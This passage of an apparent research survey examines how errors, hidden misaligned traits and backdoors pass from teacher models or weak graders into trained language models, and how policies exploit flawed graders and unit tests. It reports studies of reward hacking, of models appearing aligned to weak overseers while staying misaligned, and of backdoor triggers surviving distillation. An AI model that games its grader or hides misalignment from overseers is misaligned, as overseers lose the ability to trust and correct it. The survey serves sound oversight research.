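Reverse KL can even leave a student much worse than its teacher. Some training recipes extrapolate, meaning they also reward tokens to which the teacher gives more probability than the student's starting version did. With fairly strong extrapolation, the same 1.3% student closed about half of its lists early, while its teacher closed less than a fifth of them early. The effect was larger for the student whose common habit of running past the end of the list also made early closing more frequent. Its early-closing rate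 rose by 94.6 points with extrapolation, compared with 9 points under plain reverse KL.

Mixing in some forward KL also removes the protection. A loss that was 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points in 42 steps, and one with 20% forward KL raised it by 19.3 points. In the equations, the forward-KL update lacks the student-probability factor, so even a small share of it is much larger than a reverse-KL update multiplied by one in a thousand.

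A further experiment suggests that the delay may not apply to a teacher's ordinary habits. Li and colleagues trained a student on mathematics with reverse KL, using about 57 times the update budget of the main runs, and tracked phrases that were more common in the teacher's answers than in the student's. Of these, 1,248 appeared in none of 1,024 answers from the untrained student. By the end of training, the median phrase in this group had closed 97% of the gap to the teacher's frequency, and rarer phrases spread no more slowly. This does not contradict the early-closing results, because many of the phrases consisted of words the student already used, and a phrase missing from 1,024 answers can still be fairly likely in the right context. But absence from a thousand samples is weak evidence that a student won't pick something up. It is still unknown whether reverse KL also delays rare but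 useful behaviour.

Developers can also miss an error that has spread. Tests often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. If a model closes the list early 20% of the time, continuing is still its most likely choice, so the error doesn't show. Some Qwen3 students scored almost perfectly on greedy tests but made the error at the teacher's rate in ordinary sampling.

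### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

Piskorz and colleagues ran a similar test with a habit that affects the whole response. They instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish, trained students on tasks unrelated to language, and measured how often the students answered in Spanish. Three of the four combinations of text source and KL direction passed on the Spanish almost completely, and only reverse KL on student-written text largely preserved the student's English.

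So reverse KL gave no protection when the teacher wrote the text. The student-probability factor can explain this. After a few sentences of Spanish, even a student that would never start in Spanish gives Spanish words a high probability, so the factor is no longer small. Protection from a new habit seems to require both student-written text and a loss weighted by the student's probabilities.

Piskorz and colleagues suggest a slightly different explanation. If the text so far is in English, the teacher still gives English continuations a substantial probability despite its instructions, and reverse KL lets the student keep producing those. The two explanations are compatible. Forward KL taught the student Spanish even when training used student-written text, so the teacher must also have given Spanish some probability there.

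Reverse KL was also harder to use. Its average accuracy ranged from 35% to 72% depending on the learning rate and on who wrote the text, compared with 71% to 73% for forward KL.

### Teachers that slip at random

A teacher's error can matter even if the student never learns to repeat it, because the student may not see what a better teacher would have done. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a model that served as the truth, a teacher that learned from it imperfectly, and a student that learned from the teacher. When the student trained on a fixed dataset, it eventually moved closer to the teacher but further from the truth, which they call teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. Generating fresh responses during training largely prevented this, which they attribute mainly to more diverse data.

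Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that student-written text can have a very large advantage when the teacher's mistakes are random. In their model, the student should match the behaviour of a clean expert. The teacher follows this expert at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. An answer has H steps, which are tokens for a language model, and the student could learn any of N policies, one of which is the clean expert.

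If the student sees only complete answers written by the noisy teacher, then to come within ε of the clean expert's reward it needs about

(1 − η)^−(H+2) × log N / ε

answers. No method can do substantially better with the same data. The requirement grows exponentially with the length of the answer once η is larger than about 1/H. With a slip rate of 1%, noise multiplies the data needed for 1,000-token answers by about 24,000. For 2,000-token answers, the factor is more than 500 million.

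The reason is that long answers without a slip are rare. At a slip rate of 1% per token, only one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 has none. After the first slip, the rest of the answer shows how to continue from a situation that the clean expert might never have reached, so the student learns much less from it about what to do when it has made no mistake.

If the student writes the answers and the noisy teacher advises it at each step, the exponential disappears. An algorithm similar to on-policy distillation needs about

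H² × log N / (ε² × (1 − η)²)

rounds, so doubling the length multiplies the data by four. Each piece of advice follows the clean expert with probability at least 1 − η, however many steps came before it. The teacher's earlier slips can't derail the answer because the teacher isn't writing it.

The assumptions are demanding. This version of the result requires the student to know both the slip rate and the noise distribution, which lets it work out what the advice would have been without noise. Sriraman and colleagues can drop that requirement if the clean expert always takes a single definite action and the noise isn't too concentrated on any one wrong action. Suppose the noise chooses each wrong action with probability at most ρ. The teacher then takes the right action with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong one with probability at most η × ρ. The gap between these is

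1 − η × (1 + ρ),

and the data needed grows with one over its square.

This is the same distinction between random and systematic errors that mattered for graders. A teacher that is wrong 60% of the time, but makes any particular mistake in at most a tenth of those cases, has a gap of 0.34. If it always made the same mistake, the gap would be negative, and no amount of advice from that teacher could reveal the right action. The early-closing teachers have a positive gap because they continue the list about 80% of the time, so a student that took the teacher's most common choice at each point would never close early. Ordinary distillation instead trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so its target includes the error.

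Sriraman and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method called NAIL. The student writes answers as it will after training, for example by always choosing its most likely token. The loss then compares the noisy teacher with a version of the student that has the same noise added, so the student doesn't have to become noisy to match the teacher. They tested NAIL on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that made random errors 20% of the time. They also tested it on school mathematics problems, with a teacher sampled at a very high temperature, which makes its text erratic. NAIL clearly beat both imitation and standard on-policy distillation when the teacher was noisy, and performed about as well as both when the teacher was not.

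Student-written text can be less informative than teacher-written text. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies a student trained to match its teacher, mistakes included. If the feedback gives only the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, the student may need far more answers than if it gave the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. In the worst case, the increase is roughly proportional to the number of possible tokens, unless the number of candidate policies or a limit on how far they can differ from the teacher is smaller. Teacher-written text avoids this increase because the teacher's word choices already show what it favours. The theorem applies equally to a teacher's knowledge and its errors, so feedback on the student's choices can be slow to reveal either.

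### Feedback that removes right answers

A student can also lose right answers it already had, and reverse KL offers less protection against this. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 50% while the teacher gives it one in a million, the forward-KL update to the first token's logit is −0.5 and the reverse-KL update is about −3.5. The forward-KL update never goes below −1, but the reverse-KL update has no limit.

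In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for a student that learns from several teachers. Under forward KL, it is a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. Under reverse KL, it is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each teacher's probability to the power of that teacher's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to one. Di, Li and colleagues point out that the student's starting version can count as one of the teachers if training also penalises moving away from it.

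One example has ten possible answers, only one of which is right. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the right answer 99% of the time, and a misleading teacher has a weight of 0.1. Under forward KL, the student's accuracy can't fall below 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, whatever the misleading teacher does. Under reverse KL, accuracy depends on how low a probability the misleading teacher assigns to the right answer.

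| Misleading teacher's probability for the right answer | Student's accuracy under reverse KL |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 94% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 50% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 6% |

Reverse KL does better than forward KL at first, because moderate disagreement barely affects a confident expert. Probabilities like 10⁻¹⁸ are plausible for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the misleading teacher makes the right answer ten times less likely than a wrong one at each of 18 tokens, the ratio is 10¹⁸. These results describe the best policy under each loss, and training might stop well before reaching it. Still, an overseer can do serious damage through feedback alone if it is confidently wrong about answers the student now gets right.

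### Hidden traits

The most serious challenge to the idea that on-policy feedback limits damage comes from work on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait through training data that doesn't visibly contain it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that on-policy distillation passes on such a trait more strongly than fine-tuning on the teacher's text does.

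The researchers created each misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a safe model on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. The student was the original safe model, trained on 240 harmless prompts with up to five responses per prompt. For ordinary fine-tuning and forward-KL distillation, the student trained on the teacher's responses after the researchers removed any that a judge model rated as misaligned or incoherent. On-policy distillation used the sampled form of reverse KL, in which the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token the student chose. The researchers then measured how often each model gave coherent but misaligned responses to other prompts.

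| Model | Misaligned teacher | Fine-tuning on teacher's text | Forward KL on teacher's text | Reverse KL on student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

With all three models, on-policy students reached about 78% of the teacher's misalignment rate, compared with 54 to 57% for students that imitated its text. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each channel and averaged over teachers trained on twelve kinds of harmful response, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting.

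This result doesn't contradict the early-closing one, although it appears to, partly because fine-tuning had fewer errors to copy here. The early-closing teachers' text contained the error in a fifth of the lists, whereas Askin and colleagues had filtered out the visibly bad responses. Their experiment therefore compares the teacher's filtered text with its unfiltered probabilities, and provides little evidence about whether feedback is worse than copying the teacher's actual mistakes.

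The trait was also not very rare. In a related set of tests, the original Llama model already gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time, far above the rates of 0.1 to 0.3% at which reverse KL passed on early closing. However, the first figure counts whole responses, while the second counts a single decision.

A tendency to give bad advice can consist of many small shifts between words the student already uses, such as a little less caution or a little more certainty, so it probably doesn't depend on any single rare token. The student-probability factor doesn't slow changes in common words. Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation was merely reinforcing the few misaligned responses that the student happened to write. They removed those responses before each update, which discarded 15 to 20% of the samples. The final rates barely changed (for Llama, 39.6% with filtering and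 39.3% without), so the harmless responses were enough to pass on the trait.

Li and colleagues interpret these results the same way and connect them to their student that learned to close early while correcting a more common fault. They also cite experiments with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Backdoors survived distillation when their triggers were made of common tokens, but not when the triggers were rare.

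The student and teacher were also unusually similar here. Each teacher was the student's starting model with a small set of added weights, whereas the early-closing teachers were larger models. Matching the teacher's probabilities on harmless text may therefore have pushed the student towards the changes that had made the teacher misaligned, though these experiments don't isolate that effect.

Training time also made a difference. With Llama, on-policy distillation led ordinary fine-tuning by 2.9 points after one pass through the data and by 8.7 after three. Askin and colleagues trained until the rates levelled off, while Li and colleagues' main comparison covered only the first 42 steps.

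Other experiments in the same study test the teacher's influence separately from the text's. With forward KL, a safe teacher reduced a misaligned Llama student's rate from 75.3% to 3.3%, even though the training text consisted of the harmful responses that had made the student misaligned. A misaligned teacher could also pass on its trait through text that the safe model had written. Reading the training text is therefore a poor check on this kind of training, because the teacher's probabilities can pass on a trait that no reader would find in the responses. A grader that gives one verdict per answer supplies much less information than a teacher that scores every token, and these experiments don't test whether verdicts could pass on a hidden trait as effectively.

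The training prompts affected how much of the trait the students picked up. Askin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,500 mathematics problems in place of the 240 general prompts. Llama students trained on the general prompts reached an average misalignment rate of 67.2% with on-policy distillation and 57.6% with fine-tuning. For those trained on the mathematics problems, the rates were 24.5% and 25.6%, so on-policy distillation no longer passed on more of the trait than fine-tuning. Both rates were still well above the original model's 6.7%.

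## Overseers weaker or stronger than the model they train

The teachers in those experiments were mostly larger than their students or about the same size. An overseer can also be less capable than the policy, as people may be when they check a model's work. A policy that copies a weaker overseer could lose abilities it already has. If the overseer grades the policy's outputs instead, it may accept mistakes it can't recognise.

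### Strong models trained on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this gap by using a small language model in place of human overseers. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of training compute.

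Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, which is

(student's accuracy − weak overseer's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − weak overseer's accuracy).

If an overseer is right 60% of the time and a student trained on its labels reaches 72%, the student has gained 12 points over the overseer. If training on correct labels would have brought the student to 84%, the full gap is 24 points, and the student has recovered 50% of it. A student that only matches its overseer has recovered 0%.

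Students almost always outperformed their overseers, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak overseers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest overseers, sometimes above 40% when the gap in size was small |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

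Developers use the last task to train reward models. If they trained one on weak labels in this way, it would grade only slightly better than the weak overseer.

The students also learned some of the overseers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its overseer, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Students often agreed with their overseers on noticeably more examples than the overseers got right, which is possible only if they shared mistakes. If an overseer is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must give the same wrong label on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, although they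 had more capacity to fit them.

Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by adding a training term, called an auxiliary confidence loss, that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest overseer and the largest student, the median gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example above, that would raise accuracy from 66% to 79%. The added term helped little, and sometimes hurt, when student and overseer were close in size. It presumably works only if the student's confident predictions are right more often than the labels they contradict.

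The student learned to reproduce labels on fixed examples, so the experiments didn't test grading of a policy's own outputs. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning stage. Most of the tasks also had only two possible answers, both well within the student's effective support. The results still weaken the other half of the usual argument, because they show that imitating a flawed overseer doesn't necessarily pass on all of its errors.

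Similar gains occur in tasks with many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports that strong models trained on a weak model's action sequences consistently outperformed the weak model. Selecting steps from those sequences worked better than copying them whole. When the researchers arranged the sequences in a tree and searched it for the best combination of steps, the strong model beat a conventionally fine-tuned strong model by 11.6% on a shopping task and 11.7% on household tasks.

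### When a student can outperform its labeller

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the student's misfit, which is how far the student's answers remain from the labels after training. The theorem applies to numerical predictions, and all three quantities are average squared differences.

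Suppose the right answer to every question is 10, and the student can only learn to give the same number every time. One labeller answers 8 or 12 at random, with equal probability. Its mean squared error is 4, but the student's best fit is 10, so the student's misfit to the labels is 4 and its error is zero. Another labeller always answers 12. Its mean squared error is also 4, but the student can match it exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student's error is 4, because the student corrects only the mistakes it can't fit.

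The proof is short. Write W for the weak labeller's answer, S for the student's and T for the true one. Expanding the square gives

average of (W − T)² = average of (W − S)² + average of (S − T)² + 2 × average of (W − S) × (S − T).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving the student slightly towards the truth would also bring it closer to the labels, but the student is already as close to the labels as it can get. Dropping that term gives the theorem.

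This argument requires that the student could represent the truth, and that averaging any two functions it could learn gives another function it could learn. The second condition holds if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer. The student must also be the best possible fit to the labels, so the argument doesn't cover misfit caused by stopping training early. Charikar and colleagues relax some of these conditions at the cost of extra error terms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, but point out that the averaging condition fails for most practical models. They instead give a result about mixtures of several strong models, which doesn't need that condition.

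Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain which mistakes are hard to fit. Their student tends to give similar examples the same label. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong. For a student that always labels neighbours alike and fits the labels well enough, the bound on its error is

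d + α × (1 − 1.5 × c).

Here d is how often the student disagrees with the labels, α is the labeller's error rate, and c measures how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. The bound gets smaller as c grows.

Their test used a very crude labeller for film reviews. It counted the words "incredible" and "horrible" and chose the sentiment of the more frequent one. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representations. On negative reviews, where c was about 0.85, the labeller was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%. On positive reviews, where c was about 0.50, the student did slightly worse, with an error rate of 35% compared with the labeller's 33%. A tighter version of the bound gave 5% and 37%, so it correctly predicted that the student would improve on the labeller only for negative reviews. Lang and colleagues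 also note that a student limited to counting words could reproduce the labeller's rule exactly and learn nothing more.

Reverse KL may help a student ignore some of a weak labeller's noise. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, consider labellers that give a probability for every class. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the labeller's favourite and largely ignore the unreliable small probabilities. Under assumptions like those above, they prove that

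KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, labeller) − KL(student, labeller),

where each divergence weights mismatches by the probabilities of whichever is named first. In their experiments, reverse losses also did better than forward ones in most settings.

This differs from the protection that reverse KL gave against the early-closing error, because here the student usually gives every class a substantial probability. Concentrating on the class the labeller rates most likely doesn't help when the labeller is confidently wrong.

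### Weak graders and critics

A more direct test has a weak model score what a policy writes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used the same model as policy and grader, and a stronger model as the expert that defined true quality. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points on a 100-point scale for the stories, and by 18 points for the experiment plans.

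Training on the weak grader's scores recovered only 8% of that gain (about 3 points) for the stories and 39% (about 7 points) for the research plans. Even these figures depended on the expert, because the researchers had it score the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before those scores began to fall. Without these checks, the policy would have kept exploiting the grader.

The weak graders' scores initially correlated positively with the expert's. If training only reweights outputs, a covariance rule like the Price equation predicts that the expert's score will rise in this case. But the correlation weakened as the policy changed, and the expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton derive the rule by treating each output separately, which may be why it sometimes fails.

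Better instructions for the grader recovered at most about 35% of the gain. Repeatedly fine-tuning it on the expert's written assessments of the policy's latest outputs recovered about 80% to 100%, with far fewer expert assessments than direct training needed. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit, and the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps after every update. These experiments covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and used a language model in place of human experts.

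How well a model judges depends on more than its size. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained OPT-1.3B on preference labels from several sources. The size of the labeller made little difference, and in some cases labels from OPT-125M, about a tenth the size of the model being trained, led to better results than labels from GPT-4. The small labeller had been trained on the particular preference task, while GPT-4 relied on a prompt.

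A weak overseer can also suggest what to reconsider without deciding whether an answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak one criticise the answer, and the strong one revise it. For science questions (GPQA Diamond) and instruction-following (IFEval), the strong model was Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and the critic had 3.8 billion. For competition mathematics (AIME), they paired Qwen3-8B with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic.

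| Test | One answer, no critique | One answer after critique | Any of 16 answers right, no critique | Any of 8 revised answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

The critic solved only 40% of the mathematics problems itself, yet the stronger model's accuracy on them rose by 3.3 points, or two problems out of 60. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, because the strong model has to write two answers to produce each revised one. By that measure, critique helped on the first two tests but not on mathematics. These columns don't account for the difficulty of choosing the right answer from the batch.

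Some of the improvement probably comes from revision itself. On IFEval, the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts, the strong model still succeeded on 88.0% of prompts, compared with 77.8% without any critique. On the science questions, such misleading critiques left the model doing slightly worse than it did with none. The experiment didn't include a strong model that revised without a critique, which would have been a useful comparison.

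Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after seeing a critique. The teacher was the model with the critique, and the student was the same model without it, trained through reverse KL on text the student wrote. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

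This method never used the weak model's words as the training target, so a bad critique could do damage only through the strong model's response to it. However, the researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct revised answer and passed a check for usefulness. Checking the revised answers required an accurate grader, so the method doesn't show what a weak critic could achieve alone.

### AI labels in place of human ones

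Developers often replace human preference labels with labels from a language model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing a person's probability of preferring one response with an AI's. A bias in the AI labeller can therefore distort the policy's training objective.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of label directly. Their policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and their labeller was a much larger version. They trained a reward model on the labeller's preferences between pairs of responses. They gave the labeller each pair in both orders because language models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response for its position. Human evaluators then compared the trained policies with a baseline that had received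 only supervised fine-tuning.

| Training signal | Summaries preferred to baseline | Helpful responses preferred to baseline | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Labels from a larger model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Labels from a model the size of the policy | 68% | not reported | not reported |
| Direct scores from a model the size of the policy | 74% | 66% | not reported |

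The baseline gave harmless responses 64% of the time. On the first two tasks, policies trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. Both kinds of policy wrote longer responses than the baseline, but they still beat it after the researchers corrected for length.

A labeller no larger than the policy was nearly as useful as a much larger one. It did even better when it scored each response directly during training, without a separate reward model. A reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, so its judgements may become less reliable as the policy changes. In the helpful-dialogue experiment with direct scores, the starting policy was also the grader, so the model improved by grading itself.

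These results look better than Ye and Benton's, but they measure something different. A win rate of 68% means the policy improved on its starting point, but it doesn't show how much more the policy could have improved with a better grader. Ye and Benton measured that shortfall and found that it was large. Small models may also already be good at judging summaries of forum posts.

### Copying a strong model or using it as a grader

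When the overseer is stronger than the policy, developers can use it either to write answers for the policy to imitate or to give feedback. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two uses. Many open models had first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's preferences. The second stage brought large gains, but they could have come from switching to a stronger overseer rather than from using feedback.

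Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts for every method. One group of models imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all of them. Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. A third imitated only GPT-4's answers. Compared with imitating GPT-3.5 alone, adding GPT-4's feedback usually raised the win rate against an older model by more than ten points. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model tested, and GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing to models that had first imitated GPT-4. Experiments with Claude as the overseer gave similar results.

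This is good evidence that earlier comparisons overstated the benefit of feedback. It is weaker evidence about grading a policy's own outputs, because each pair contained one answer from the policy and one from the teacher. The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This can promote an answer that the policy would rarely have written, so the feedback stage also involved some imitation of the teacher.

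Sharma and colleagues came closer to a pure test with PPO, in which a reward model scored only the policy's own answers during training. The gain was at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and the resulting model was about 20 points behind one that imitated GPT-4. They suspect that limited computation held PPO back, so these results probably understate what grading can do.

The overseer, GPT-4, also judged the final answers. This should have favoured models trained on its preferences, although GPT-4 might also prefer text that resembles its own. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger base models may produce more good answers for a grader to identify.

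In a small simulation by Sharma and colleagues, imitating a teacher led to a higher average reward than learning from feedback, even though the feedback had no grading errors. The policy had 100 possible answers. The teacher usually gave answers around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student gave answers around the 40th. The simulated grader used the true reward to label 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, but feedback did worse because those pairs contained almost no excellent answers. The researchers add that feedback could have done better than imitation if the student had sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile. A strong grader is therefore most useful to a policy that already gives, at least occasionally, better answers than the grader typically would.

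In another test, changing which model wrote the graded answers made little difference. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% after training on preferences that included its own answers and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced them. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model's abilities apparently mattered more than whether it had written the answers, at least for DPO on pairs that also contained a teacher's answer.

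### Is judging easier than answering?

The case for weak graders depends on judging an answer being easier than writing one. Sharma and colleagues think this is often true of people, who can recognise an excellent answer even when they lack the ability or motivation to write one. They cite evidence that language models, by contrast, are often better at writing answers than at judging them, and so don't extend their conclusions to human feedback.

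Even a grader with no special talent for judging can be useful. It can solve the problem itself and accept only candidates that match its own answer. Let a be the probability that the grader's answer is right, and m the probability that a wrong candidate matches the grader's answer when that answer is also wrong. If the grader's success is independent of the policy's, it accepts right candidates with probability a and wrong ones with probability (1 − a) × m. Youden's J is then

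a − (1 − a) × m.

Suppose the policy is right 70% of the time, the grader is right only 40% of the time, and m is 5%. Of 1,000 candidate answers, the grader accepts 280 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted answers are right. A policy that perfectly imitated the grader would be right only 40% of the time. If there are many ways to be wrong, a weak grader can therefore improve a policy by selecting among its answers, even when training the policy to imitate the grader would make it worse.

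With only two possible answers, any two wrong answers match, so m is 100% and J is 2a − 1. The same overseer would then have a J of −0.2 and make the policy worse. It would have to be right more than half the time to improve the policy.

Real graders can do better than this by checking an answer's reasoning, or worse by trusting a convincing argument. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a grader missed far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's, which suggests that stronger models' mistakes can be harder to recognise. Lee's self-grading policy shows that a model can have some judgement that it doesn't use when answering, and Ye and Benton's graders show how quickly training can exhaust that judgement. None of these studies measures how well one overseer judges and answers the same questions, so they don't establish whether judging or answering is easier in general.

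### When overseer and policy share mistakes

The benefit of a grader that matches answers depends heavily on m, which is how often the overseer's and the policy's wrong answers match. In the next table, m varies while the overseer's accuracy stays at 40% and the policy's at 70%.

| Wrong answers that match | Youden's J | Right answers among those accepted | Accuracy after perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
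| 5% | 0.37 | 97% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 76% | 40% |
| 67% | 0 | 70% | 40% |
| 90% | −0.14 | 63% | 40% |

A model that perfectly imitates its overseer ends up as accurate as the overseer, whether or not the two made the same mistakes before training. When the overseer grades the model's own answers instead, shared mistakes can make training lower the model's accuracy rather than raise it, even if the overseer is right just as often. A developer who knows only the overseer's accuracy therefore can't predict whether its grades will help.

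These figures assume that the overseer has the same chance of success on every question and that its attempts are independent. In practice, it may repeatedly make the same mistake on the same question. Its grades then consistently reward the wrong answer, and if the policy gives that answer often enough, training can lead to the same result as imitation. So grading gives lasting protection only against mistakes that the policy remains very unlikely to make.

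Zhu and Kang's answer key, made from the policy's own mistakes, is close to the worst case. A grader that shares the policy's weights might miss similar errors, but the policy can still improve, as Lee's self-grading experiment shows. Ye and Benton's weaker results are consistent with shared mistakes, but they didn't test a different grader of equal ability, so they can't rule out that their graders were simply poor.

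It is uncertain how far a strong policy will share a weaker overseer's mistakes. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their overseers' errors, which is encouraging. But those overseers were small language models, and the students may never have learned to predict a small model's mistakes. Future models will probably be good at predicting people, which could make human mistakes much easier to reproduce. Burns and colleagues also tested artificial errors and found that students outperformed their overseers by more when the errors were harder to imitate.

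An overseer may also be unable to recognize the policy's mistakes. Jin and colleagues cite *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang et al., 2025), which found that strong models could satisfy a weak overseer on prompts the overseer understood while remaining misaligned on prompts it did not. Tests limited to questions the overseer can judge would not detect this misalignment.

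## Errors found in real graders

The graders that developers use in ordinary training contain errors that nobody planted. Researchers can use these graders to test whether policies find flaws when no experimenter has chosen a convenient trigger.

### Which way real graders err

Gupta and Joshi found that the direction of a grader's errors depends mostly on what it checks and who built it.

| Grader | Usual error | Example |
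|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares answers with a key | Rejects right answers | Accepts 86 to 93% of right answers in mathematics, and only 35 to 58% in general science |
| Unit tests supplied with a benchmark | Accept wrong programs | An automated attacker found a wrong program that passed on 28.5% of sampled software-repair tasks |
| Unit tests a language model wrote to repair weak ones | Reject right programs | 61.9% of the new tests were defective |
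| Language model as judge | Accepts wrong answers | One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems |

The judge in the last row also rejected 16.2% of right answers, so its Youden's J was about 0.50. In the same study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

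Rejecting correct answers usually does limited damage. In one comparison, models trained with an ordinary rule-based checker averaged 51.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 54.5% when a small model corrected the checker's wrong rejections. The damage can be much worse when a grader accepts wrong answers. In one study, the only grader was a model trained to score individual reasoning steps, and the small model being trained fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on school mathematics.

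A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how useful it will be in training. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while those at least 92% accurate improved it. But another grader that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker raised the trained policy's accuracy by only 0.8 points.

The survey's evidence is limited because it relies heavily on Qwen models, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for long tasks that require a model to use tools. They compare only the direction of results across studies because the models and training budgets differ too much to compare the size.

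### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out as random ones do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm this does, using an analysis plan fixed before the experiment. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Another project later generated about 105 extra tests per exercise.

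Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Five runs graded the programs with the original tests, and five with the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the trained models on exercises not used in training.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained on them were only 0.20 points less accurate on the new exercises. Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. That bound is a little less reassuring given that training raised accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either condition.

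Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged about 48% of them wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, unreasonable inputs or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so GRPO gave all of the group's positive score to those programs.

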